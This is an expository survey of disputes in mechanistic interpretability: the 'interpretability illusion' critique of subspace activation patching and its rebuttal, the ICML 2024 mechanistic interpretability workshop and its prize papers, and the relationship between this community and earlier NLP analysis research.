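A patch along *v* changes the output only if the two prompts' activations differ along *v* and movement along *v* can affect later computation. A direction that the model uses has both properties, but *v* can also get them by combining two unrelated directions. Activations differ between the prompts along the first, called causally disconnected, but it has no effect on the output. Movement along the second, called dormant, could change the output, but activations stay constant along it on ordinary inputs.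 If *v* is the sum of the two, patching along *v* uses the difference along the disconnected direction to push the activation along the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. The network multiplies a number *x* by $W_1 = [1,0,1]$ to get three hidden values, then adds them up with the weights $W_2 = [0,2,1]$. The first hidden unit is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant because it is always 0. The third carries *x* to the output.

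Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run in which it is 5. The hidden values are [1, 0, 1] and [5, 0, 5]. Patching the third unit gives [1, 0, 5] and an output of 5, as it should. Now patch along $v = [1,1,0]/\sqrt{2}$ instead:

1. The projections are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the difference is $4/\sqrt{2}$.
2. Multiplying this by *v* gives [2, 2, 0].
3. Adding it to [1, 0, 1] gives the hidden values [3, 2, 1].
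4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The third unit still holds 1, and the extra 4 came through a unit that is never active in normal use. Anyone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network stores its input in *v*.

### A direction in GPT-2's eighth layer

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John". A position signal from the circuit's S-inhibition heads determines whether the name mover heads attend less to the first or the second name. This signal has two values, so one direction could plausibly carry it.

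The team ran DAS on the residual stream and on the layer 8 MLP, both at points between these groups of heads. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Wang and colleagues had found that the layer 8 MLP contributed little to the task. This MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a weight matrix called the down-projection turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Neuron activity along at least 2,304 dimensions therefore has no effect on the layer's output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the directions perpendicular to them form its row space.

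Each patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, and success meant that the model now preferred the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues' main measure was the fractional logit difference decrease:

$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}$$

It is 0% if the patch does nothing, and above 100% if the patched model ranks the wrong name above the right one. Interchange accuracy counts only the cases where the prediction flips.

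| What they patched | Fractional decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's null-space component, even though that component cannot affect the output by itself. The toy network showed the same pattern. Overfitting to particular sentences is an unlikely explanation, since the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

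The residual-stream direction did much better. It kept most of its effect (127.5%) when the team removed the part that the three name movers can't read. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, which the team had calculated separately. Random directions had a similarity of about 0.03. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend using DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking by other means what a direction does.

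The layer might still contain two real position signals that normally cancel out, and the patch might have exposed one of them. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, and that nobody has a good definition of the "true" explanation. In the experiment that gives their best evidence against this possibility, they trained DAS on the activations of an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the output of the real one. The direction they found had a stronger effect than the original. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so directions like this can exist merely because a layer sits between two components that communicate.

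### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

Makelov and colleagues also used dormant pathways to explain why ROME, the fact-editing method, succeeds in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. ROME rewrites the down-projection *W* by adding a rank-one matrix $ab^{\top}$. If *x* is the neurons' activation, the edit and a patch along *v* change the layer's output by

$$\text{edit: } (b^{\top}x)\,a \qquad\qquad \text{patch: } (p_A-p_B)\,Wv$$

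A subspace patch and a rank-one edit both add a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output. For any patch at a given token, there is a rank-one edit that changes the output there in the same way. This edit uses the subject's activation as the key and the patched output as the value. It also applies to every other token, but the team found that this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions.

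Conversely, they also approximated real ROME edits in GPT-2 XL by intervening on a single direction of the neurons' activation. The match was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the null-space part of the direction, the rewrite score, Hase and colleagues' measure of success, fell below 0.001.

So a layer that plays no part in recalling where the Space Needle stands may still be a good place to edit that fact. The landmark's name affects the layer's neurons in a way that the down-projection normally ignores. The edit connects this neuron activity to a direction that makes the model answer "Paris". This would explain why Hase and colleagues found causal tracing to be a poor guide to editing.

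The explanation is plausible but not fully tested. Hase and colleagues' main results are for GPT-J, a different model. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues' edits had generalized best at layer 18, just below the range where the approximation is close. Makelov and colleagues also judged the edits only by the rewrite score and the overall disturbance to the layer, not by whether related facts changed accordingly. They use the word "illusion" only for the inference that a successful edit shows where the fact is stored, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

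### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and five colleagues (2024) published the rebuttal, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The first author is Zhengxuan Wu of Stanford, not the Wu of the paper on group operations. They accept that the effect will be common but reject the word "illusion", writing, "These are simply discoveries about distributed representations."

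They first argue that the null-space test misclassifies good directions as illusions. In the toy network, Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit, [0, 0, 1], as a sound direction. But it isn't perpendicular to the null space of the output weights, which contains [0, −1, 2]. It splits into a null-space part, [0, −0.4, 0.8], and a row-space part, [0, 0.4, 0.2]. Patching from 5 into 1 along the row-space part alone moves the output only a fifth of the way, to 1.8, so the direction counts as an illusion under the critics' reading of the test.

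This result depends on the length of the row-space part, which is about 0.45. Wu and colleagues use it at that length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace that it spans, which means stretching it to length 1 first. Wu and colleagues mention this in a footnote and write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this example it removes the problem. The rescaled patch adds [0, 1.6, 0.8], the hidden values become [1, 1.6, 1.8], and the output is 5. The same formulas give results for the illusory direction:

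| Direction | Full patch | Row-space part at its own length | Row-space part rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, [0, 0, 1] | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Illusory, [1, 1, 0]/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The counterexample therefore fails against the test that Makelov and colleagues ran. But in the table, the illusory direction also passes that test. The toy network has only one output, so its row space is a single direction, and any patch along it produces the right answer. This makes the network too small to show whether the test works. In GPT-2, the row space has hundreds of dimensions, and the test did separate the two directions.

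Wu and colleagues make a better argument in their appendix. If we rotate the hidden layer's axes so that one lies along the illusory direction, the network computes *x* − *x* + *x*. The illusory direction carries the first copy of *x*, its partner carries the second, and the third unit carries the last. This description is as accurate as the one with a disconnected unit, a dormant unit and a working unit. A patch along the illusory direction replaces the first copy, and the arithmetic gives no reason to consider that copy less real than the third.

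Makelov and colleagues had conceded this for the toy network. For real models, they argue that attention heads and MLPs have different functions, so an explanation should not mix their activations freely. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which units an explanation should use, and experiments on outputs alone cannot settle that. The random-weights experiment is more relevant because it bears on whether the MLP learned the signal at all, but the reply does not discuss it.

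### Why 4.2% counts as a failure or a warning

Both sides got nearly the same figures for GPT-2. In their own runs, Wu and colleagues found an interchange accuracy of about 70% for the residual-stream direction and 4% for the MLP direction. They take 4% to mean that DAS found nothing. GPT-2 does the task correctly about 92% of the time in Makelov and colleagues' setup. In an earlier study of another language model, Alpaca, the Stanford group reached about 85%. A researcher who followed their practice would have discarded the MLP direction and so would not have been misled by it.

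They also distrust the fractional measure because it can be large even when the model's behavior hardly changes. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

Makelov and colleagues anticipate and answer this kind of objection in their preprint. Four heads write the position signal and three others are its main readers, so no single component should be expected to flip the answer. Three components with an effect of this size would flip it if their effects add up.

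The hypothetical model with a probability of 0.505 is also unlike GPT-2, which starts with a clear preference. A decrease of 46.7% would take "Mary" from about 33 times as probable as "John" to between 6 and 7 times as probable. This would count as a failure under interchange accuracy because "Mary" would still be more probable, even though the model would have become much less confident.

Nobody disputes that the MLP direction, with an accuracy of 4.2%, is a bad account of how GPT-2 chooses the name. But patching a learned direction can have a sizeable effect (46.7%) that patching the whole layer does not have (−8%). The critics are right that a strict accuracy threshold would have prevented the mistake here, but it would not always work if illusory directions can also reach high accuracy.

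In Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts, patching along the directions that DAS found often changed the model's answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower, while patching the whole MLP did very little. But the team trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may represent only "return the other prompt's answer" and would probably fail on other facts. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as evidence about DAS, which has learned parameters and needs testing on new examples. It weakens the explanation of fact editing less, because a ROME edit is also fitted to a single fact.

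Wu and colleagues thank Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on an earlier draft of their reply. The reply is labelled "Preprint", and it isn't clear that any journal or conference ever reviewed it. A referee who reworked the example would probably have found the error about rescaling, although these three well-informed opponents had read a draft.

### What ICLR published

The reviewed version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), keeps the title and all the GPT-2 figures in the table above. It is shorter, and refers readers to the preprint as the full version. Some of the differences bear on the dispute:

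| | Preprint | ICLR version |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger's role | Thanked for pushing back on the framing and helping to write parts | Co-author |
| The problem, according to the abstract | Changing behavior and finding features are aims that "diverge" | "Naïve" approaches can produce illusions |
| How common it is, according to the abstract | The authors "present evidence" that it is prevalent | The authors argue that it "ought to be" prevalent |
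| Overfitting | A concern when DAS sees few names | The introduction adds that the effect seems strongest with a small dataset |
| Toy network | Main text | Appendix, with one weight changed from 2 to −2 |
| Whether "illusion" is the right word | Discussed at length | Not discussed in the main text |
| Patches and fact edits | Each approximately implies the other | The main text covers only the step from patches to edits, and calls the edits "equivalent" |

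The workshop version's abstract is close to the preprint's on the first two claims. The ICLR version is more cautious about how widespread the problem is and attributes it more to how researchers use the method. It is slightly bolder on fact editing, since it drops "approximately" from its list of contributions. Its main text also omits the preprint's discussion of cancelling signals, which bears on whether the effect is an illusion at all.

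Makelov and colleagues thank the anonymous reviewers for helpful feedback but do not describe it. Readers cannot tell from comparing the versions which changes came from the reviewers, which from Geiger, and which from the page limit.

Some mistakes survived review. The caption of the main results table describes the fractional measure the wrong way round, with higher values meaning a less successful patch and 100% meaning no change. The text defines it correctly. With the changed weight in the appendix, the illusory direction must be [1, −1, 0]/√2. The appendix gives this vector but also describes the direction as the sum of the first two units, which would produce an output of −3 in the example above. It also calls the third unit disconnected, when the disconnected unit is the first. None of this affects the conclusions, but a reviewer who worked through the example would have noticed.

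Geiger co-authored both a paper with "interpretability illusion" in its title and a reply that rejects the term. The two papers agree on the mathematics of patching, the main figures for GPT-2, and the value of DAS in the residual stream, so a person could accept most of both. Neither comments on his having co-authored both, and the ICLR version of the first paper does not cite the reply. Someone who reads only the conference proceedings will not learn that the method's developers, including a co-author of the paper, had disputed the paper's central term.

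### How later researchers judge the dispute

Some later work treats the original paper mainly as practical advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching experiments because they take place in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. It also chooses subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, rather than those with the largest effect on the output.

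*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites both sides and describes a related failure that is harder to explain away. Its example is a hypothetical language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", with one added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The rest of the model does not use this neuron. A learned direction can combine it with the direction the model uses for grammatical number, so that patching from "the man" to "the woman" changes "is" to "are". A researcher would conclude that the model makes verbs plural for women, which is false by construction.

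In this example, the model uses the second direction all the time, so it isn't dormant. Sutter and colleagues report finding such features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in ordinary DAS. They conclude that even with such simple maps, matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. This supports Makelov and colleagues' warning and weakens the defense that high interchange accuracy is enough protection. It does not settle whether the MLP direction in GPT-2 should be called an illusion.

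Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call the dormant-pathway explanation disputed and ask more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching the whole hidden layer from 5 into 1 raises the output by 4. The illusory direction contributes +4, its partner −4, and the third unit +4.

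Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect and so favors directions that are opposed by others the patch leaves out. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They propose comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training.

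By that standard, the MLP direction in GPT-2 is inflated, at 46.7% against −8%. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated is also inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6%. An excess therefore doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, and a researcher still needs other evidence, such as which heads write to it and which read from it.

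## The first dedicated workshop: ICML 2024 in Vienna

Reviewers from across machine learning assessed the conference papers described so far. On 27 July 2024, mechanistic interpretability researchers held their own one-day workshop at ICML in Vienna, with specialists running the reviewing. In his forum announcement, Neel Nanda called the event "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". The main tracks of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had indeed all accepted mechanistic interpretability papers by then.

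### Organizers and program

The ICML (2024) workshop website lists seven organizers. Fazl Barez was a research fellow at Oxford, Max Tegmark a professor at MIT, and Mor Geva an assistant professor at Tel Aviv University and a visiting researcher at Google. Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin were doctoral students at Berkeley, Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, and Atticus Geiger belonged to the research group Pr(Ai)²R. The conference's program entry, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* by Barez, Chan and colleagues, lists all of them except Geiger. Four of the seven had taken part in the disputes described above: Chan and Nanda over group operations, Tegmark over the Pizza algorithm, and Geiger over patching subspaces.

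The organizers wrote that industry and academia were pursuing separate lines of work, with slightly different notation and terminology, and that they wanted to bring the two together. The program also included people who had disagreed in print. David Bau, who co-wrote the ROME paper on editing facts, gave the opening talk, and Asma Ghandeharioun, who co-wrote the critique of it, spoke in the afternoon. Chris Olah followed her over a remote link. The panelists were Geiger, Naomi Saphra of Harvard, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. Biderman co-wrote the coset paper, and Conmy co-wrote the indirect object identification (IOI) paper. The rest of the day consisted of talks on accepted papers and two hours of posters.

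Nobody seems to have published an attendance figure for the workshop. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 9,095 attendees, in person and online, for the whole conference, which had 30 workshops. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 edition, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the first workshop highly successful but gives an attendance figure only for the second.

### Rules that put novelty first

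Submissions could be either four or eight pages long, plus references and appendices of any length. Reviewers did not have to read the appendices, where a decisive control experiment can easily end up in this field. Review was double-blind. Because the workshop was non-archival, authors could submit papers that were under review elsewhere or due to appear at other workshops, but not papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference or journal.

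Submissions closed on 29 May and authors received decisions 25 days later, on 23 June, whereas ICLR took almost four months to decide on its 2023 papers. The workshop's schedule had no period for authors to respond to reviewers, so reviewers could select papers but had little opportunity to improve them.

The workshop accepted 93 papers. Its website doesn't give the number of submissions, so its acceptance rate can't be compared with the 27.5% that ICML reports for that year's main track.

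According to the call, reviewers would judge "the originality and novelty, the technical strength, and relevance to the workshop topics". The call also invited rigorous negative results, open-source software, datasets, coding tutorials, clear explanations of known concepts, and position pieces. Some of these fit the originality criterion poorly, since a tutorial can be excellent without containing anything new, and a negative result is original only if reviewers give credit for new findings about old methods. Such findings explicitly count as original under the NeurIPS and ICML guidelines described earlier, but reviewers for this workshop had to decide for themselves.

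The organizers clearly wanted critical work. In their list of topics, they asked what mistakes past studies had made, whether popular techniques suffered from undiscovered illusions, and whether interpretability could beat simpler baselines in a "fair fight". The advice given to the developer who had asked about a tooling paper also had little to do with novelty. It was to give examples of hard tasks that the tool had made easy, so that researchers would want to use it, and to discuss existing software packages. This was sensible, but usefulness was not among the stated criteria.

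No reviewer or author seems to have published an account of the reviewing, so the five prize-winning papers are the best remaining evidence of how submissions were judged.

### First prize: the geometry of concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a theory of how a model represents facts such as that a mammal is a kind of animal. Every token has an unembedding vector, which the model compares with its final activation to score that token as the next one. Park and colleagues first rescale these vectors with a whitening transformation, so that they vary equally in all directions:

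$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\bigl(\gamma(y)-\mathbb{E}[\gamma]\bigr)$$

Here $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token *y*. They then estimate a vector $\ell$ for each concept from the tokens that belong to it. Their theory predicts that the step from a general concept to a narrower one is at right angles to the general one:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}})$$

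The theory also predicts that alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions. The team reported that 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, fitted the theory in the language model Gemma.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on lists of random words, which should not fit, and found similar right angles and simplices. The animal categories also formed simplices when they replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. This is partly because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine between two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in *n* dimensions, or 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048. Whitening pushes the vectors further towards right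 angles.

The critics illustrate the problem with made-up categories. Suppose that whitening has made the vectors for six tokens, *a* to *f*, perpendicular and of length 1. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* on its own a "lant". If the vector for a concept is the average of its tokens, then

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{3}{9} = 0$$

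The predicted right angle appears even though the categories mean nothing. (The forum version of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses the sum of the tokens instead of their average, which would give 1 − 3 = −2. The slip does not affect the argument.)

One of the prize-winning authors commented on an earlier forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, agreeing that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines". The team had added several to a new version of the preprint. In one, they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, so that a category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running". The right angles remained, as the blegg example would suggest, because the narrower category's tokens were still a subset of the broader category's. The team then split the data so that this was no longer true, and the right angles remained only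 for the original vectors.

This last control is good evidence that the right angles are not entirely an artifact. In the same comments, the critics called the new shuffling controls "much better", though they still worried about what the method implied for steering a model's behavior. The later paper *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also supports a middle position. It reports that hierarchical geometry is real and robust, but traces it to how often words appear near one another and finds that it need not depend on exact right angles.

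In a reply, the author presents the new baselines as a response to the forum criticism, which came after the workshop awarded the prize. A random control is one of the first things a specialist might ask for, but the workshop's reviewers either did not ask for one or did not insist on it. One commenter compared the paper to saliency maps that fail basic checks, and added, "Workshops aren't too important, but I'm still surprised about this".

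ICLR published the paper in 2025, with tests on a second family of models, LLaMA-3, and chose it for an oral presentation. Choe's website says this put it in the top 1.8% of submissions. At the same conference, Golechha and colleagues presented their critique as a poster based on a blog post for ICLR.

### The other four

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar et al., 2024) won second prize for a method of reading what an activation encodes. Huang and colleagues train a second network to generate inputs that would give the original model nearly the same activation. The activation encodes whatever those inputs have in common. In a small model trained to count how often a letter occurs, inputs with three and four *g*'s produced similar activations before the first MLP and clearly distinct ones after it. A layer later, the activation still encoded the number three but hardly distinguished *g* from other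 letters. Huang and colleagues confirmed this account by activation patching. They also applied the method to the heads of the IOI circuit, and the results agreed with what Wang and colleagues had inferred with more laborious methods.

Third prize went to a paper that tested existing circuits, including that one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common assumptions about circuits into statistical tests:

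- *Equivalence:* on a random example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- *Independence:* once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network says nothing about how well the full model does.
- *Minimality:* every connection in the circuit matters more than a connection added at random.

They applied the tests to four circuits discovered in trained models and two synthetic circuits built into a model by hand.

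| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year ("from 1973 to 19…") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI circuit had passed a minimality test in its original paper, but that test was for heads, and the researchers could disable other parts of the circuit first. Shi and colleagues tested individual connections and could remove about 20% of them from the IOI circuit, and about half from the circuit that chooses years, with little effect. They also measured faithfulness one example at a time, a stricter procedure that a reviewer of the IOI paper had raised at ICLR.

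The two GPT-2 circuits that failed all three tests were still significantly more faithful than random subnetworks containing 90% of the model's connections. The passes also need some caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they detect no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one. The caption of their results table reverses the symbols, equating a tick with rejecting the hypothesis that the circuit is sound.

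*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) received an honorable mention. Mueller points out that methods such as activation patching miss causes when several are each sufficient to produce the effect. If two people throw balls at a glass and either ball would break it, the glass still breaks when one ball is taken away. The IOI team had seen something similar when they disabled the name mover heads and backup heads took over.

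Mueller also argues that even if A causes B and B causes C, A may not cause C. *Review on causality for mechanistic interpretability in ICML 2024*, a reader's summary of the paper, gives an example: a rolling stone makes a hiker act, and the action saves the hiker's life, but it would be odd to conclude that the stone caused the hiker to survive. A researcher who traces a circuit link by link can make the same mistake.

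The other honorable mention, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, evaluates sparse autoencoders on models trained on records of chess and Othello games. Researchers know some of the properties that matter in a board position, so they can check whether an autoencoder recovers them. They have no comparable list for ordinary text. The paper also proposes a new way to train the autoencoders.

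### Did the prizes predict main-track acceptance?

Four of the five papers later appeared in a main conference track. ICLR published the first-prize paper, and NeurIPS 2024 published *InversionView* and the papers on circuit tests and board games. Mueller's paper does not seem to have appeared in a main track.

Five papers are weak evidence that specialists and general reviewers agree closely. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the other 88 accepted papers, or of the rejected ones, also reached a main track. If half of all the workshop's papers eventually did, five drawn at random would include at least four successes about 19% of the time, so the prize committee would not have needed any special insight. Some of the five may also have been under review at a main conference already, as the rules allowed. Main-track acceptance is also an imperfect standard. The workshop and ICLR agreed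 on the first-prize paper, but neither decision settles the critics' objection.

The top two prizes went to a new theory and a new method, while the three papers that mainly examined existing methods received third prize and the honorable mentions. This order fits criteria that put novelty first, although the judges may simply have thought the top two papers were better. Two of those three papers also offered something new to use, one statistical tests with software and the other a training method. Mueller's paper, which offered an argument and recommendations, is the only one without a main-track version, but he may never have submitted it to a main track.

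## Two research communities and the complaint that reviewers do not know the field

One complaint about peer review in mechanistic interpretability is that the reviewers don't know the subject. Olah and Jermyn, for example, defended qualitative evidence against reviewers who expect the tables found in a more mature science. Researchers who were analyzing language models before 2020 complain that mechanistic interpretability researchers don't know the earlier work. Both complaints depend on what counts as the field, and the name "mechanistic interpretability" is ambiguous.

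### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* distinguishes four senses of "mechanistic interpretability", and which papers came first depends on three of them. It appeared at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language-processing models.

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations |
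| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations |
| Narrow cultural | Any research that comes from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI systems, especially language models |

Suppose a linguist finds a neuron that is active whenever the subject of a sentence is plural. The finding is mechanistic only in the two broad senses. If the linguist then changes the neuron's value and the model switches from "is" to "are", the finding is also mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. The narrow cultural sense depends on how the author entered the field, so no experiment can make the finding mechanistic in that sense.

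Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work, including that on induction heads, which explains only one step in such a path. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that explanations should be "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". Roughly, they should concern the model itself, refer to things really present in it, show how one step causes the next, and be possible to disprove if wrong.

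In practice the boundary has often followed social ties. In a 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda gave no strict definition and wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper, but did not class ROME itself as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace activation patching to two 2020 papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues.

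The different senses of "mechanistic interpretability" matter when choosing reviewers. An expert on probing, which means training a small classifier to predict a property from a model's activations, belongs to the field in the broad senses of the term but not in the narrow cultural one. If such an expert rejects a paper on circuits, the authors may complain that the reviewer was unqualified, while the reviewer may think the authors ignored ten years of relevant research.

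### How the two communities formed

By 2016, natural language processing (NLP) researchers were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar, but many had trouble finding an audience at first. Their main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), added an interpretability and analysis track to its main conference in 2020.

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" the same year, in the Circuits thread on image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated interpretability research on images. Machine learning researchers paid much less attention to language than to images at the time. Saphra found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference.

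The circuits approach was new in computer vision, but when Olah and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already studying them through attention patterns, individual neurons and probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the newcomers' goals and methods for studying these models as a direct continuation of the existing field.

The main difference was cultural. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning. They entered the field because they thought language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed, and the newcomers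 may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling models through their internal representations, but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the neglected work included direct precedents and better baselines.

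These posts come from one side of the dispute. They show that several established researchers were annoyed, but not how many papers had the problem or whether reviewers noticed it. The precedents that Saphra and Wiegreffe list are stronger evidence because anyone can look them up.

In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that without proper experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Critics called for baselines to expose this. Five years later, the paper on the geometry of concepts that won first prize in Vienna lacked the same sort of control. A reviewer who knew the probing literature but had never traced a circuit might have been better prepared to judge that paper than one with the opposite experience.

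### BlackboxNLP, the older venue

BlackboxNLP has met every year since 2018. It meets alongside EMNLP, another large language-processing conference, except in 2019, when it met alongside ACL. The ninth edition is due in Budapest in late October 2026. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that BlackboxNLP immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference.

Unlike the ICML 2024 workshop, BlackboxNLP has an archival track. Its 2025 *Call for Papers* allows submissions of up to eight pages, which go through double-blind review. Accepted papers appear in the proceedings in the ACL Anthology, the association's online library, and authors can't publish them elsewhere. Authors may add a ninth page to the final version to address reviewers' comments. A separate non-archival track accepts two-page abstracts, which may describe unfinished work or papers that have appeared in other venues,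 and which do not go through double-blind review.

The schedule for the 2026 edition allowed 53 days between the direct submission deadline and the decisions, about twice as long as in Vienna. Authors could also submit papers that already had reviews from ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by several conferences.

Researchers who wanted formal publication and review by interpretability specialists therefore had a suitable venue before the Circuits thread began. Few of the newcomers used it. In the slides for a talk on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe write that members of the mechanistic interpretability community rarely attend ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". Belinkov publicly invited them to submit in 2023, and the workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability that year to bring the two groups together. Nanda conceded that the newcomers had tried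 to engage with academic conferences but not with these specialized venues.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers had some practical reasons for not submitting to NLP venues. ACL's preprint policy discouraged people who were used to posting their results immediately, until the association changed it. BlackboxNLP now accepts papers regardless of when a preprint appeared. An archival workshop paper also can't be submitted later to the main track of NeurIPS or ICLR, which carries more prestige. Some of the research was also a poor fit for NLP venues, since a network that adds numbers modulo 113 doesn't process language. None of these reasons applies to work on a circuit in GPT-2 that researchers had posted on a forum and did not intend to submit to a main track.

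The two communities have since become less separate. BlackboxNLP's 2025 call lists mechanistic interpretability as a topic, and that year's edition included a shared task to benchmark methods for locating circuits and causal variables. One of its organizers was Aaron Mueller, whose paper on missed causes had received an honorable mention at the ICML workshop.

### Casper's charge of reinvention

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT working on interpretability and adversarial attacks (AXRP, 2023), criticized the newer community from within AI safety. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, one of a series of forum posts, he argued that a small, closely connected group had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of research. He had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects rather than spend much time on the literature. As evidence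 that the group's interests were narrow, he cited a survey of interpretability he had helped write, in which only one of 21 subsections was about circuits.

Casper's most detailed example is superposition. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 about "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. According to Casper, deep learning researchers had been studying much the same thing since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement", and the 2020 article mentioned their work only in passing and without a citation. He also found that in 2016 Arora and colleagues had used "polysemous" for words with several meanings and "superposition" for the vectors that represent them.

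The two concepts differ slightly. If a network mixes two features across two neurons, a change of axes can give each feature its own axis, but this is impossible if it stores three features in two neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* is about the second case, so the closest precedent Casper cites is a 1989 paper by Thorpe on representing more concepts than there are dimensions. Casper grants that Olah's group discussed related work much more thoroughly by 2022. But he criticizes the limited discussion of earlier work in a paper from that year on a new activation function, which makes neurons in a layer compete. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, had already used a form of such competition.

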